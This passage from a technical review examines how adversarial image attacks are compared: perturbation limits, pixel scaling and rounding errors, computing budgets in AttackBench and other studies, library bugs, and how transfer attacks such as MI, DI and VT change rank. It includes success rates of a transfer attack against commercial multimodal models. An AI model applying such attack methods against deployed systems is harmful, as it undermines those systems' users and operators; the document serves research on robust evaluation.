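| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| AWT | 50.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
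| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| P2FA | 30.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| FAP | 17.1% | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The best and worst untargeted attacks are the same at both limits, but BFA, AWT and MEF reverse order. Their averages are close, so the reversal could be partly chance. On one target, however, BFA led MEF by 8.4 points at 16/255 and trailed it by 1.8 points at 4/255. The 1.8-point gap is only nine images out of 500, so it is clearer that BFA lost its lead than that MEF overtook it.

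The targeted test at 4/255 is almost useless for ranking these attacks because six of the seven score zero. PGD still produced the chosen label on 99.4% of images on the surrogate itself, so the zeros don't mean that the attacks stopped working altogether. Wang, Zheng and colleagues call this test overly strict and advise against using it as the main one.

The case against 16/255 is only partly convincing. At that limit, PGD succeeded on only 6.2% of the images while OPS reached 71.9%, so the size of the change alone can't explain OPS's success. The smaller limit also has a drawback, because the five attacks ranked between OPS and PGD span only about three points, compared with 34 at 16/255.

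Success rates can also fall steeply between neighbouring limits. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (Pei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested a conventional transfer attack on detectors of AI-generated faces. The attack succeeded on 43.4% of images at 16/255, 15.4% at 8/255 and 5.2% at 4/255. A rerun that halves the limit could therefore get about a third of the original success rate even if the code is correct.

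The same pattern appears with current commercial models. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) introduced FRA-Attack and tested it on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which all accept images. With 300 steps, its average success rate was 4.0% at 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255, 60.0% at 16/255 and 80.0% at 32/255. With 50 steps at 16/255, the rate was 29.0%, so halving the limit from 16/255 lowered the success rate about as much as cutting the steps to a sixth.

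Success rates can hit a ceiling well below 100% when the test counts every wrong label, including those that were wrong before the attack. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) ran seven attacks on medical images at limits from 2/255 to 32/255. On models other than the surrogate, the six attacks that used a single surrogate had average success rates between 80.5% and 81.4%. But the models had been trained to classify ImageNet photographs, with no further training on the medical images. They probably mislabel most of these images before any attack, which would leave the attacks little room to differ.

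### When the limit changes without anyone noticing

A rerun can copy the published limit exactly and still apply a different one, most often because the pixel scale differs. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) gives its limit as ε = 16 with a step size of 2, which makes sense if pixel values run from 0 to 255. Many programs store them from 0 to 1, where a limit of 16 has no effect because no value can change by more than 1. The opposite mistake, applying 16/255 to values between 0 and 255, allows a change of only 0.06 of a brightness level. Wu and colleagues used the 0-to-1 scale for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and the 0-to-255 scale for ImageNet in the same study. An ℓ2 distance of 3 on the 0-to-1 scale equals 765 on the 0-to-255 scale.

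Normalisation can shrink the limit less visibly. Most image models take shifted and rescaled pixel values, so an attack has to apply its limit before normalisation or convert the limit to the new scale. Curl and colleagues subtract 0.5 from each value and divide by 0.5, so the inputs run from −1 to 1. On that scale, a change of 8/255 is four brightness levels instead of eight. The usual ImageNet normalisation divides by about 0.225, which reduces 8/255 to less than two levels. Failing to convert the limit can make a strong attack look weak, and it can change the ranking if only one attack's code has the error.

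Attacks work with continuous values, but an ordinary image file stores whole numbers, so saving an attacked image rounds its values. When the original image and the limit are both in whole brightness levels, rounding to the nearest level can't push a change past the limit. But a limit of 0.03 is 7.65 levels, so a change of that size rounds up to 8 and exceeds the limit.

When an attack looks for the smallest change that works, rounding pixel values to whole numbers can undo it. Carlini and Wagner found that rounding rarely affected FGSM at a limit of 0.1, or about 25 pixel levels, but that it mattered for their own attack because the changes were much smaller. They counted successes only after rounding, and when rounding undid an attack, they searched nearby whole-number images for one that worked.

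Zhang and colleagues showed that the timing of rounding can reverse a ranking. With 100 steps on ImageNet, their own attack averaged an ℓ2 distance of 0.28 when it adjusted each step for rounding, beating DDN's 0.43. When they rounded only at the end, its average rose to 1.43, more than three times DDN's. For a 299 × 299 colour image, a distance of 0.28 equals changing about 2% of the pixel values by one level each, so small rounding errors across the image can exceed it.

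Saving the altered image, reloading it, and comparing it with the original on the 0–255 scale is a quick way to catch most of these mistakes. With a limit of 8/255, the largest difference should be no more than 8. If it is 2, the attack did not run with the reported limit.

Like cutting the number of steps, raising the perturbation limit without raising the step size can leave an attack unable to reach the limit. Wang, Zheng and colleagues avoid this by setting the step size to a quarter of the limit.

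### Why a limit does not carry over to other data

Scionis and colleagues list the standard limits for two datasets and three measures of distance, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Measure | What it adds up | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Largest change to any value | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| ℓ2 | Square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| ℓ1 | Sum of the sizes of all changes | 12 | 40 |

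The ImageNet limit is half the CIFAR-10 limit under ℓ∞ but six times as large under ℓ2, mainly because ℓ2 distance grows with the size of the image. If each of n values changes by the same amount c, the distance is c·√n. An ℓ2 limit of 0.5 therefore lets every value in a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 values) change by about 2.3 levels, but only by 0.33 levels in a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph (150,528 values). Using the CIFAR-10 limit on ImageNet would push many attacks' success rates toward zero. Dong and colleagues divided the distance by √n on ImageNet because their models took images of different sizes.

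A limit in one measure has no exact equivalent in another. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, more than three times the standard ℓ2 limit. But the ℓ2 limit lets an attack change a single value by half the brightness range, far more than a limit of 8/255 per value allows. Different attacks suit different measures. When Scionis and colleagues let a selection procedure divide 12,000 passes among smallest-change attacks, their modified version of APGD received 9,000 under ℓ1 but only 2,900 under ℓ2, partly because some of its competitors work only with certain measures.

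The content of the images also matters. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, so they stay readable at limits that would visibly damage a photograph. *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (2020) points out that when two unaltered images from different classes lie within ε of each other, an attack may turn one into the other. A model that keeps its original label will then be wrong about the second image, so a successful attack at that limit does not necessarily mean that the model made a mistake.

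*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) recommended choosing perturbation limits to suit each dataset and reporting full curves. It found that 12 of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 included results for only one limit.

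## When have two attacks had the same computing budget?

Researchers who propose an attack usually run it and its baselines for the same number of steps and treat the comparison as fair. The comparison is fair if every attack does the same amount of computation per step, as PGD and its simplest variants do, but many other attacks do several times as much. Cinà and colleagues list uneven computing budgets among the recurring flaws in tests of attacks.

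### Steps, passes, queries and seconds

FAB can take far more passes than steps. It moves an image toward the nearest decision boundary, the border where the model switches from one label to another. When it targets one chosen wrong label, as it does in AutoAttack, each step takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Without a chosen label, it needs a gradient for every wrong class to find the nearest boundary, which means nine backward passes per step on CIFAR-10. Cinà and colleagues recorded 363 forward and 1,629 backward passes per image for this version on one network, which is consistent with about 181 steps of two forward and nine backward passes each.

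| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Passes per step | Passes in 100 steps | Steps in 2,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2 | 200 | 1,000 |
| FAB, one chosen label | 3 | 300 | 666 |
| PGD, gradient averaged over five copies | 10 | 1,000 | 200 |
| FAB, no chosen label | 11 | 1,100 | 181 |

In a study that allows each attack 100 steps, untargeted FAB gets 5.5 times as many passes through the model as PGD. If FAB does better, the extra passes may be the reason.

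Counting passes treats a forward pass and a backward pass as equal amounts of computation. The running times in AttackBench suggest that this is about right, at least for one undefended CIFAR-10 network. The AdvLib versions of PGD and FAB made nearly the same total number of passes. PGD took 261 seconds for 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes, and FAB took 268 seconds for 363 forward and 1,629 backward passes. A pass count can still mislead if some passes run only part of the network, as in Hou and colleagues' version of PGD, which reuses earlier layer outputs.

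For attacks that query a target over the internet, researchers usually count queries, because each one may cost money or attract attention. (Tests on language models often count calls or arithmetic operations instead.) A query count leaves out everything the attacker computes at home. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a review of attacks without access to the target's weights, show how much this can hide. They compared three attacks in a setting where the attacker also has four surrogate models:

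- Square Attack, which ignores the surrogates, needed 2,317 queries on average.
- ODS-RGF, which uses the surrogates to choose which changes to try, needed 1,242.
- A simple combination needed 117. It first computes a transfer attack on the surrogates and runs Square Attack only on the images where that fails.

The paper that introduced ODS-RGF found it more efficient than plain Square Attack. The combination reverses that ranking, and it succeeded on every image, compared with 97.7% for ODS-RGF. But the 117 queries don't include passes through the surrogates. An attacker who pays for queries would choose the combination, but a group with one graphics card would also want to know how long the first stage takes.

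### One cap for 102 implementations

Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench around a cap on passes. They collected 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks from six public libraries and the inventors' own code. The targets were five CIFAR-10 networks, attacked on the full test set, and four ImageNet networks, attacked on 5,000 images. They report 815 experiments in total, but the ones they itemise, 510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet, add up to 650.

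Each implementation may use at most 2,000 passes per image, counting forward and backward passes together. An attack that uses one of each per step therefore gets 1,000 steps. The benchmark enforces the cap by wrapping the target model in a layer that counts the passes for each image. This avoids editing the code of 102 implementations, which could introduce errors. Once an image has used its 2,000 passes, the wrapper returns a correct prediction for every forward pass and a zero gradient for every backward pass, so the attack keeps running but makes no further progress. The wrapper also stores the best perturbation found so far.

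Cinà and colleagues ran the implementations with their default settings. The main exception was C&W. They shortened most versions of it to fit the cap, because those versions run 10,000 steps several times over.

AttackBench scores attacks by the smallest change they find, so it runs each fixed-limit attack, such as PGD, ten times at different limits. Under ℓ∞, the search starts at a limit of 1/255. It doubles the limit after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one limit that works and one that doesn't, then narrows the gap between them.

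The ten runs share the 2,000 passes, so PGD gets about 100 steps per run. A smallest-change attack such as DDN gets 1,000 steps in a single run. This split is reasonable if the aim is to find the smallest change, but a group that tests only at 8/255 could use all 2,000 passes for one PGD run of 1,000 steps. The AttackBench ranking therefore doesn't show which attack would do best in that test.

Attacks with the same cap can also do different amounts of computation, and FGSM and VFGA both did far less than PGD. FGSM used 40 forward and 20 backward passes per image, most of them to search over limits, and could not use the other 1,940. VFGA, an attack that changes few pixel values, stops early and averaged 388 forward and 18 backward passes on CIFAR-10.

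### How AttackBench scores an attack

The score compares each attack with an imaginary best attack, a*. For every image, a* uses the smallest successful change that any of the tested attacks found. Let ε₀ be the smallest perturbation limit at which a* leaves the model with no correct answers, and let ρ be the model's accuracy on unaltered images. A(a) is the area under attack a's curve of robust accuracy from zero to ε₀. The attack's local optimality on one model is

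LO(a) = (ρ·ε₀ − A(a)) / (ρ·ε₀ − A(a*))

An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ leaves the full area ρ·ε₀. The numerator is therefore the area that the attack being scored removes, and the denominator is the area that a* removes. The score is 1 for an attack that matches a* on every image and 0 for one that never succeeds.

Global optimality is the average over the M models in the test:

GO(a) = (LO₁(a) + … + LO_M(a)) / M

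In the earlier ten-image example, attack A needed changes of 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 12, 12, 12, 12 and 12 brightness levels, and attack B needed 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7 and 15. If both lists have the images in the same order, the best attack a* needs 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 6, 7, 7, 7 and 12, so ε₀ is 12.

The area an attack removes equals the average gap, across images, between ε₀ and the change the attack needs. The gap counts as zero for any image where the attack needs more than ε₀. The average is 4.7 levels for A, 5.4 for B and 6.8 for a*. Local optimality is an attack's average divided by that of a*, which is 4.7/6.8, or 69%, for A and 5.4/6.8, or 79%, for B.

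The scores depend on which attacks are in the benchmark. If someone adds an attack that finds smaller changes, a* improves and the older attacks' scores generally fall. Updating the scores doesn't require rerunning the older attacks, since AttackBench stores the distance for every image. The hardest image also strongly affects the scores, because ε₀ has to be big enough for a* to succeed on it. One unusually robust image widens the range and pushes the scores of all attacks that eventually succeed closer to 100%.

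### Which attacks lead

The table shows the two highest global optimality scores that Cinà and colleagues published for each dataset and distance measure. ℓ0 counts how many values change, regardless of how much they change. σ-zero, FMN, PDPGD and DDN are smallest-change attacks. Targeted APGD tries several wrong labels and keeps the best result.

| Measure | Dataset | First | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
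| ℓ0 | CIFAR-10 | σ-zero, 98.4% (292 s) | FMN, 85.3% (279 s) |
| ℓ0 | ImageNet | σ-zero, 99.8% (345 s) | FMN, 87.5% (359 s) |
| ℓ1 | CIFAR-10 | PDPGD, 93.2% (280 s) | APGD, 90.9% (892 s) |
| ℓ1 | ImageNet | APGD, 98.0% (1,086 s) | PDPGD, 97.3% (339 s) |
| ℓ2 | CIFAR-10 | DDN, 92.9% (278 s) | APGD, 92.9% (709 s) |
| ℓ2 | ImageNet | DDN, 98.6% (336 s) | Targeted APGD, 98.1% (325 s) |
| ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10 | Targeted APGD, 97.6% (626 s) | APGD, 97.5% (712 s) |
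| ℓ∞ | ImageNet | Targeted APGD, 99.2% (359 s) | PDPGD, 98.2% (409 s) |

The times appear to cover one batch of 128 images for CIFAR-10 and 32 for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 scores are averages over five networks, but the times match those of the slowest network in the detailed results.

Only σ-zero has a large lead. Most of the other gaps are below one point, and the top two attacks under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 are tied to the first decimal place. APGD does well even though it is a fixed-limit attack and had to split its passes among several runs.

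Several of the benchmark's makers also helped invent σ-zero, DDN or FMN, and two wrote AdvLib, the library used for many of the best results. The code is public, and the wrapper applies the same cap to every attack, so other groups can check the rankings.

Cinà and colleagues also found that nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient, so its size doesn't determine how far the image moves. None of the attacks in first place uses a fixed step size. The step-size finding fits the evidence on APGD's self-adjusting steps, but the benchmark compares complete attacks, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either feature.

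Some attacks use much less computation than their rank suggests. VFGA scored 80.2% on CIFAR-10 under ℓ0 with a fifth of the allowed passes. On ImageNet, however, it scored 71.2% and, with no limit on the size of the change, succeeded on only 63.6% of the images.

### The same attack in different libraries

A rerun often takes its baselines from a public library, and the choice of library can matter more than the choice of attack. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, APGD scores 90.9% with its original code and about 26% with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to one default setting. ART starts five runs at each perturbation limit, whereas the original starts one. The extra runs use up the allotted passes before the search reaches the smaller limits.

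Five restarts could only make the attack stronger if computation were unlimited, but under a cap they made it one of the weakest attacks in the benchmark. A group that lowers the cap without checking the default settings could weaken one of its baselines in the same way.

A second gap appeared on ImageNet, where AdvLib's version of APGD scored 95.9% under ℓ2 and 97.0% under ℓ∞, while the original code scored 36.2% and 39.1%. A likely cause is that the original defaults to the standard loss and AdvLib to the DLR loss, but Cinà and colleagues report no run with the losses swapped, so this is unproven. On four of the five CIFAR-10 networks, the two versions scored within three points of each other under ℓ∞, so a group that checked its code only on CIFAR-10 would probably have missed the problem.

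Some code also wastes backward passes. Cinà and colleagues found versions of FAB and C&W that compute the gradients of two logits separately and then subtract them. Subtracting the logits first gives the same result with one backward pass instead of two. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, ART's ℓ2 version of C&W used 476 forward and 1,523 backward passes per image and found an adversarial example for 61.2% of the images, with no limit on the size of the change. AdvLib's version used 801 forward and 799 backward passes and succeeded on 99.9%.

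The oddest case is APGD in the TorchAttacks library. Under ℓ∞ on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, it made one forward pass and no backward passes, and its success rate was 5.2%. Since it never computed a gradient, those successes were probably images that the network already misclassified. When Cinà and colleagues ran a test with one image per batch instead of 128, the same library's APGD was among the best attacks, with a score of 98.5%.

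The failed run still has a score of 66.0% in the detailed results, although an attack that succeeds on no new images should score zero under the formula. A middling score is therefore not enough to show that an attack ran, and the success rate and pass counts need checking too.

Cinà and colleagues say they found five programming errors, and they describe three:

- The original code for BB, an attack that follows the decision boundary, crashes unless the model misclassifies every starting image.
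- DeepFool in TorchAttacks fails on a batch if an image's label equals the number of classes.
- The ℓ0 version of FMN in FoolBox crashes during the projection step.

A crash at least announces itself. The wrong number of restarts or an unsuitable loss produces a complete set of plausible results.

### The case for running time

Suya and colleagues object to fixed step counts for a different reason. They argue that an attacker wants the highest success rate in the time available and has no reason to stop after 10 or 40 steps just because earlier papers did. A fixed number of steps puts attacks with faster steps at a disadvantage, since they could have taken many more in the same time. They recommend running every attack until its success rate levels off and, where resources are limited, giving each attack equal time.

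They tested this on transfer attacks, using a machine that many small groups could afford, with one GTX 1080 Ti graphics card (11 GB of memory). They took 100 ImageNet photographs that all the target models classified correctly and computed the attacks on four surrogate models together, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. From 20 variants of iterative FGSM, they chose 11 with a wide range of running times. Each targeted attack ran for 100 steps in one comparison. In another, it ran for 30 minutes per batch of five images, or ten hours for all 100 images.

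One pair of attacks, MIDI-FGSM and SMI-FGSM, changed places when compared at equal running times instead of equal numbers of steps. MIDI-FGSM adds momentum to iterative FGSM and randomly resizes the image at each step, while SMI-FGSM stabilises each gradient using information from different regions of the image. With DenseNet-201 as the target, MIDI-FGSM was slightly behind at equal numbers of steps, even after 100, but it ran nearly twice as fast and was ahead at equal times. Its success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80% as it ran longer. It reached that level in less time than 40 steps took with Admix-FGSM, a slower attack that blends in parts of other images.

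The result shows that comparing attacks at the same number of steps can rank the wrong one first, but matching their running time may not be the only fix. If SMI-FGSM is slower because it computes more gradients per step, matching the number of passes through the model would also correct the comparison.

The argument for measuring budgets by time is stronger when an attack does a lot of work outside the target model. Suya and colleagues compared two query attacks that see only the target's final label. One uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to all earlier queries to choose the next, and the other, RayS, uses a much simpler search. On the Inception-v3 network, Bayesian optimisation succeeded more often at low query counts, but RayS succeeded much more often at equal running times. Fitting the statistical model takes more time and memory with every query, and neither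 a query count nor a pass count includes that work.

When the target returned a score for every class, Square Attack beat the Bayesian method on both measures, so changing the unit doesn't always change the winner.

Running transfer attacks for longer also raises the problem of when to stop, because the attacker can't see the success rate on the target. Success on the surrogates was a poor guide in this experiment, since the attacks fooled them almost immediately, long before success on the target stopped rising. The loss on the surrogates was no better. On an adversarially trained version of Inception-v3, one attack's success rate peaked after about ten steps, while its loss on the surrogates kept improving until the end of the run. Letting each attack run for 30 minutes and reporting its best step would therefore overstate what a real attacker could achieve, because the attacker would have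 to guess which step was best.

### What running time depends on

An attack's running time depends on the code and the machine as well as the attack itself. The AttackBench results for the undefended CIFAR-10 network under ℓ∞ show how much the code can affect running time on the same type of graphics card.

| Attack | Library | Forward passes | Backward passes | Local optimality | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
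| PGD | AdvLib | 1,000 | 990 | 96.9% | 261 s |
| PGD | FoolBox | 1,000 | 990 | 95.4% | 727 s |
| FGSM | TorchAttacks | 40 | 20 | 56.2% | 8 s |
| FGSM | ART | 40 | 20 | 56.2% | 32 s |
| C&W | AdvLib | 758 | 756 | 61.0% | 207 s |
| C&W | ART | 1,346 | 651 | 42.3% | 2,270 s |

The two versions of PGD made the same number of passes, but FoolBox's took 2.8 times as long. The benchmark may have caused part of this difference. Its search soon assigns different limits to different images, and among fixed-limit attacks, only AdvLib's can handle a batch with mixed limits. Other libraries would have to split such a batch into smaller groups, which makes less use of the graphics card's ability to work in parallel. With one image per batch, all five leading attacks, including one from FoolBox, took between 9 and 12 seconds.

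The same caution applies to APGD's slow times in the ranking table. Under ℓ1 on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the original code took 892 seconds and scored 97%, while AdvLib's version took 284 seconds and scored 96%. Most of the threefold difference in time between the original APGD and PDPGD therefore comes from the code.

Batch size can also favour one attack over another. Suya and colleagues used batches of five so that even the attack that needs the most memory would fit on their card. An attack that needs less memory could have used larger batches and might have finished more steps in the same 30 minutes. Giving each attack its best batch size would remove this disadvantage, but the ranking would then depend on how much memory the card has.

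Suya and colleagues acknowledge that running times are hard to standardise across hardware and that both approaches have merits. They ran one experiment at a time on an otherwise idle machine, so their times are comparable with each other. Cinà and colleagues measured time on a shared cluster and warn that times from different hardware may not be comparable. Their optimality scores don't have this problem, because they depend only on the distances found within the cap. A group with an older card can therefore check an AttackBench score directly, but it can compare running times only among attacks it has run itself.

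### Adding time to the cost of a perturbation

Time doesn't have to be a fixed allowance. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, treat it as part of what an adversarial example costs the attacker:

B = ‖x′ − x‖ + θ·T

The first term is the size of the change, measured by ℓ0, ℓ2 or ℓ∞, and T is the time needed to compute the change. The weight θ sets how much time matters. At θ = 0, only the size of the change counts, as in a standard test. A larger θ describes an attacker with less computing power or less patience.

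Sheatsley and colleagues applied this measure to 576 attacks, 568 of them new, which they built by taking eight known attacks apart and recombining the pieces. The pieces included four losses, three ways of weighting the gradient by feature, three measures of distance and four methods of updating the image. Each attack could also use a random start, a change of variables that keeps pixel values in the valid range, both or neither.

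Running all the attacks in one framework on one machine removes most of the differences between libraries that distort the times in AttackBench, but the attacks still differ in how much computation they need. DeepFool and JSMA, for example, need a separate gradient for every class, so their computation grows with the number of classes. Sheatsley and colleagues say that researchers have largely overlooked this computation.

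They ran the attacks for 1,000 steps on seven datasets, three of images and four of network traffic, malware or phishing websites. They ranked each attack by the area between its accuracy curve and the lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each budget, an idea similar to AttackBench's a*. No single attack was best at every budget.

Some of the new combinations also beat known attacks on the usual measure, the size of the change needed to push accuracy below 1%. On MNIST, the best new ℓ2 attack needed half as large a change as C&W, which ranked 69th of 192. Under ℓ∞, the best new attack needed a change 8% smaller than the strongest known attack, a version of APGD.

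To see whether time changes the ranking, Sheatsley and colleagues varied θ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and compared the resulting orders. On MNIST, the answer depended on the measure of distance:

- Under ℓ0, the ranking changed substantially as soon as time counted at all.
- Under ℓ2, it drifted gradually as θ grew.
- Under ℓ∞, the attacks that did well at θ = 0 did equally well at θ = 2.

As time gained weight, the rankings on different datasets also became less alike.

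These results indirectly suggest how slower hardware would affect the rankings. When T is measured in seconds, a machine that takes twice as long for every attack doubles T, which changes B exactly as doubling θ would. The stable ℓ∞ ranking on MNIST should therefore stay the same on a somewhat slower machine, whereas the ℓ2 ranking might change. The equivalence fails if the new machine slows some attacks more than others, for instance because one no longer fits in memory at the same batch size.

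## Do transfer attacks keep their order under equal settings?

Changing the number of steps, or the number of gradients computed per step, can reverse a published ranking of transfer attacks. More steps can make a transfer attack weaker, because it is optimized on a surrogate but scored on a different model. This seldom happens with white-box attacks. Ten steps may be best for one transfer attack and far too few for another. Many transfer attacks also compute several gradients per step, so two attacks with the same number of steps can differ twentyfold in computation.

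### Fitting the surrogate too closely

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer*, compare poor transfer to overfitting, in which a model fits its training data so closely that it does worse on new data. In a transfer attack, the surrogate is like the training data and the target model is like the new data. Because the attack follows the surrogate's gradient, it also exploits quirks that other networks don't share.

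Yin and colleagues computed attacks on the network Inception-v3 and tested them on Inception-v4. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the networks classified correctly and a perturbation limit of 16/255. All the attacks except FGSM took ten steps. Their own attack, AI-FGM, is based on Adam, a popular method for training networks.

| Attack | Success on the surrogate | Success on the target |
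|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.2% | 32.1% |
| I-FGSM | 100.0% | 27.5% |
| PGD | 99.8% | 18.9% |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0% | 54.3% |
| AI-FGM | 100.0% | 60.7% |

FGSM has the lowest success rate on the surrogate but beats I-FGSM and PGD on the target. Besides overfitting, one reason may be that I-FGSM tends to change the image less. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full 16 levels, whereas I-FGSM takes ten steps of 1.6 levels, so a pixel that goes up seven times and down three times ends only 6.4 levels from its original value. Yin and colleagues found that success on the target rose steadily as the limit on pixel changes increased.

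PGD does even worse than I-FGSM, probably because its random start leaves many pixels too far from the perturbation limit to reach it in ten short steps, as in the white-box tests by Tramèr and colleagues. AI-FGM leads I-FGSM by 33 points and PGD by 42, so the choice between these two very similar baselines matters.

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), which introduced MI-FGSM, tested the effect of adding steps. As the number rose from one to ten, I-FGSM's success on other models gradually fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. Yin and colleagues went up to 20 steps and found that success on the target declined for I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and AI-FGM, though AI-FGM stayed ahead throughout. For I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, they set the step size to the limit divided by the number of steps, so a 20-step run took steps of 0.8/255. With this setting, adding steps makes each step smaller without lengthening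 the path. In later benchmarks that kept the step size fixed, many attacks kept improving well beyond ten steps.

### How momentum works

MI-FGSM, or MI for short, follows a running total of gradients instead of the latest one:

gᵗ⁺¹ = μ · gᵗ + ∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)‖₁

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(gᵗ⁺¹) )

The total g starts at zero, and μ sets how much of it carries over to the next step. Each gradient is divided by the sum of the absolute values of its entries, so every step contributes equally. At μ = 1, the usual setting, old gradients keep their full weight, so the newest gradient supplies a tenth of the contributions at step 10 and a fiftieth at step 50.

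This steadies the search early on, because one unusual gradient can't reverse its direction. In a long run, however, it makes the attack slow to change direction. If a pixel's gradient has been positive for 40 steps, it takes about 40 equally strong negative gradients to reverse the pixel's movement.

### What an input copy costs

The diverse inputs method (DIM, or simply DI) leaves the update alone and computes the gradient on a randomly resized and padded version of the current image:

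gᵗ = ∇ₓL(θ, T(xᵗ), y)

T is the random transformation. The attack still adds its perturbation to the untransformed image. A perturbation that works at several sizes and positions should depend less on how one network processes the image.

A single random transformation gives a noisy gradient, so many attacks average over N of them:

gᵗ = (1/N) · Σₖ ∇ₓL(θ, Tₖ(xᵗ), y)

Each transformed image Tₖ(xᵗ) is an input copy that needs its own forward and backward pass. Ten steps with 20 copies each take 200 forward and 200 backward passes, the same as 200 steps of PGD.

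Variance tuning (VT) adds random noise to each copy. As Wang and colleagues write the rule, VT starts with the gradient at the current image, adds the average gradient of the noisy copies, and subtracts the current gradient. The current gradient cancels out, leaving the average over the copies, so VT fits the formula above with noise as the transformation. Wang and colleagues nevertheless group VT with MI as a gradient-based attack and put DI in a different category. A benchmark that equalises the number of copies only within each category would therefore not necessarily give VT and DI the same number.

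### Ten steps suit some attacks better than others

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, a study they updated in 2025, compared 23 transfer attacks at a limit of 16/255. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs that four convolutional networks all classified correctly, and they also tested the attacks against 11 defences, including Google's commercial image recognition service. Published attacks often combine several techniques, so Zhao and colleagues reduced each one to its main idea and sorted them into five families:

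- Three attacks use momentum.
- Five transform the input, including DI and VT.
- Five disrupt features in the middle layers of the surrogate.
- Five modify the surrogate itself.
- Five train a separate network, a generator, to produce the perturbation.

The three momentum attacks converged within ten steps. More steps did not reliably raise success on the target and sometimes lowered it. This also happened when the target was a vision transformer, a network of a very different design, or PubDef, a defence trained specifically against transfer attacks. The other iterative families needed more steps, and Zhao and colleagues gave them 50 in the main comparison.

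Wang and colleagues describe ten steps as common practice for untargeted transfer attacks. At ten steps, momentum attacks are near their peak, but many others have not yet converged. A group that cuts every attack from 50 steps to ten may therefore see MI move up the ranking, even with the same models and images.

The number of steps can also reverse the order of attacks within a family. NI is a version of MI that computes its gradient slightly ahead of the current image, in the direction the attack has been moving. Zhao and colleagues found that NI beat MI only in the early steps.

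Their main comparison uses suitable settings for each family but doesn't equalise computation. MI computes one gradient at each of ten steps. DI and the other transformation attacks compute five gradients at each of 50 steps, or 250 per image. For 5,000 images, MI needs 50,000 forward passes and as many backward passes, while DI needs 1.25 million of each. MI would probably not benefit from 240 more steps, but the comparison doesn't show how well it would do if it used the extra passes on copies of each image.

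The attacks also change images by different amounts under the same perturbation limit. Zhao and colleagues report image-quality scores that convert to a root-mean-square change per pixel value of about 14.6 brightness levels for MI, 10.2 for DI and 10.0 for PGD. Averaged over four undefended targets, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, MI succeeded on 62.8% of the images, DI on 76.2% and PGD on 54.3%. Larger changes may explain some of MI's lead over PGD, but they can't explain much of DI's.

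Zhao and colleagues say that their findings still hold at 8/255, but the order of individual attacks from different families can change. Averaged over the same four targets, CDA, which uses a generator, beat DI 94.6% to 76.2% at 16/255 but lost to it 41.3% to 62.8% at 8/255.

### Twenty copies against one

The clearest reversal in the study comes from attacks computed on Inception-v3 and tested on ResNet-50.

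| Attack | Copies per step | Passes per step | Success rate | Images out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VT | 20 | 40 | 68.62% | 3,431 |
| DI | 1 | 2 | 65.38% | 3,269 |
| DI | 20 | 40 | 76.46% | 3,823 |

VT leads by 3.2 points in the first two rows, but DI leads by 7.8 points when both attacks use 20 copies. The extra copies raise DI's success rate by 11.1 points. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of this size, because when Zhao and colleagues repeated their main tests five times on 1,000 images, the standard deviation was at most 1.3 points for any attack.

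Some of the original papers compared attacks as in the first two rows. VT, Admix and SI (which scales the pixel values) use several copies by default, and the papers that introduced them compared them with single-copy versions of DI and TI (which shifts the image). Zhao and colleagues found that DI, the earliest of the five attacks, beat the other four when all of them used the same number of copies.

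*Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, describes another misleading practice. Researchers often test a new attack by adding it to an old one and comparing the combination with the old attack alone. For example, the paper that introduced Admix compared Admix plus SI with SI. Such a test can show that adding Admix improves SI, but it can't show that Admix is a better attack than SI.

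DI does not lead in every setup. In Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, which runs ten steps and adds momentum, DI ranks below VT and Admix.

*Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests several newer attacks, including its own attack FRO, with 10, 17, 21, 26, 37 and 101 copies per step. All the experiments ran on one RTX 3090 graphics card with 24 GB of memory. More copies generally helped, but some attacks gained much more than others, which Liu and colleagues attribute to redundant copies. Their main comparison used 21 copies for every attack. Because the gains are uneven, one attack's lead over another may shrink or grow if both use 101 copies instead.

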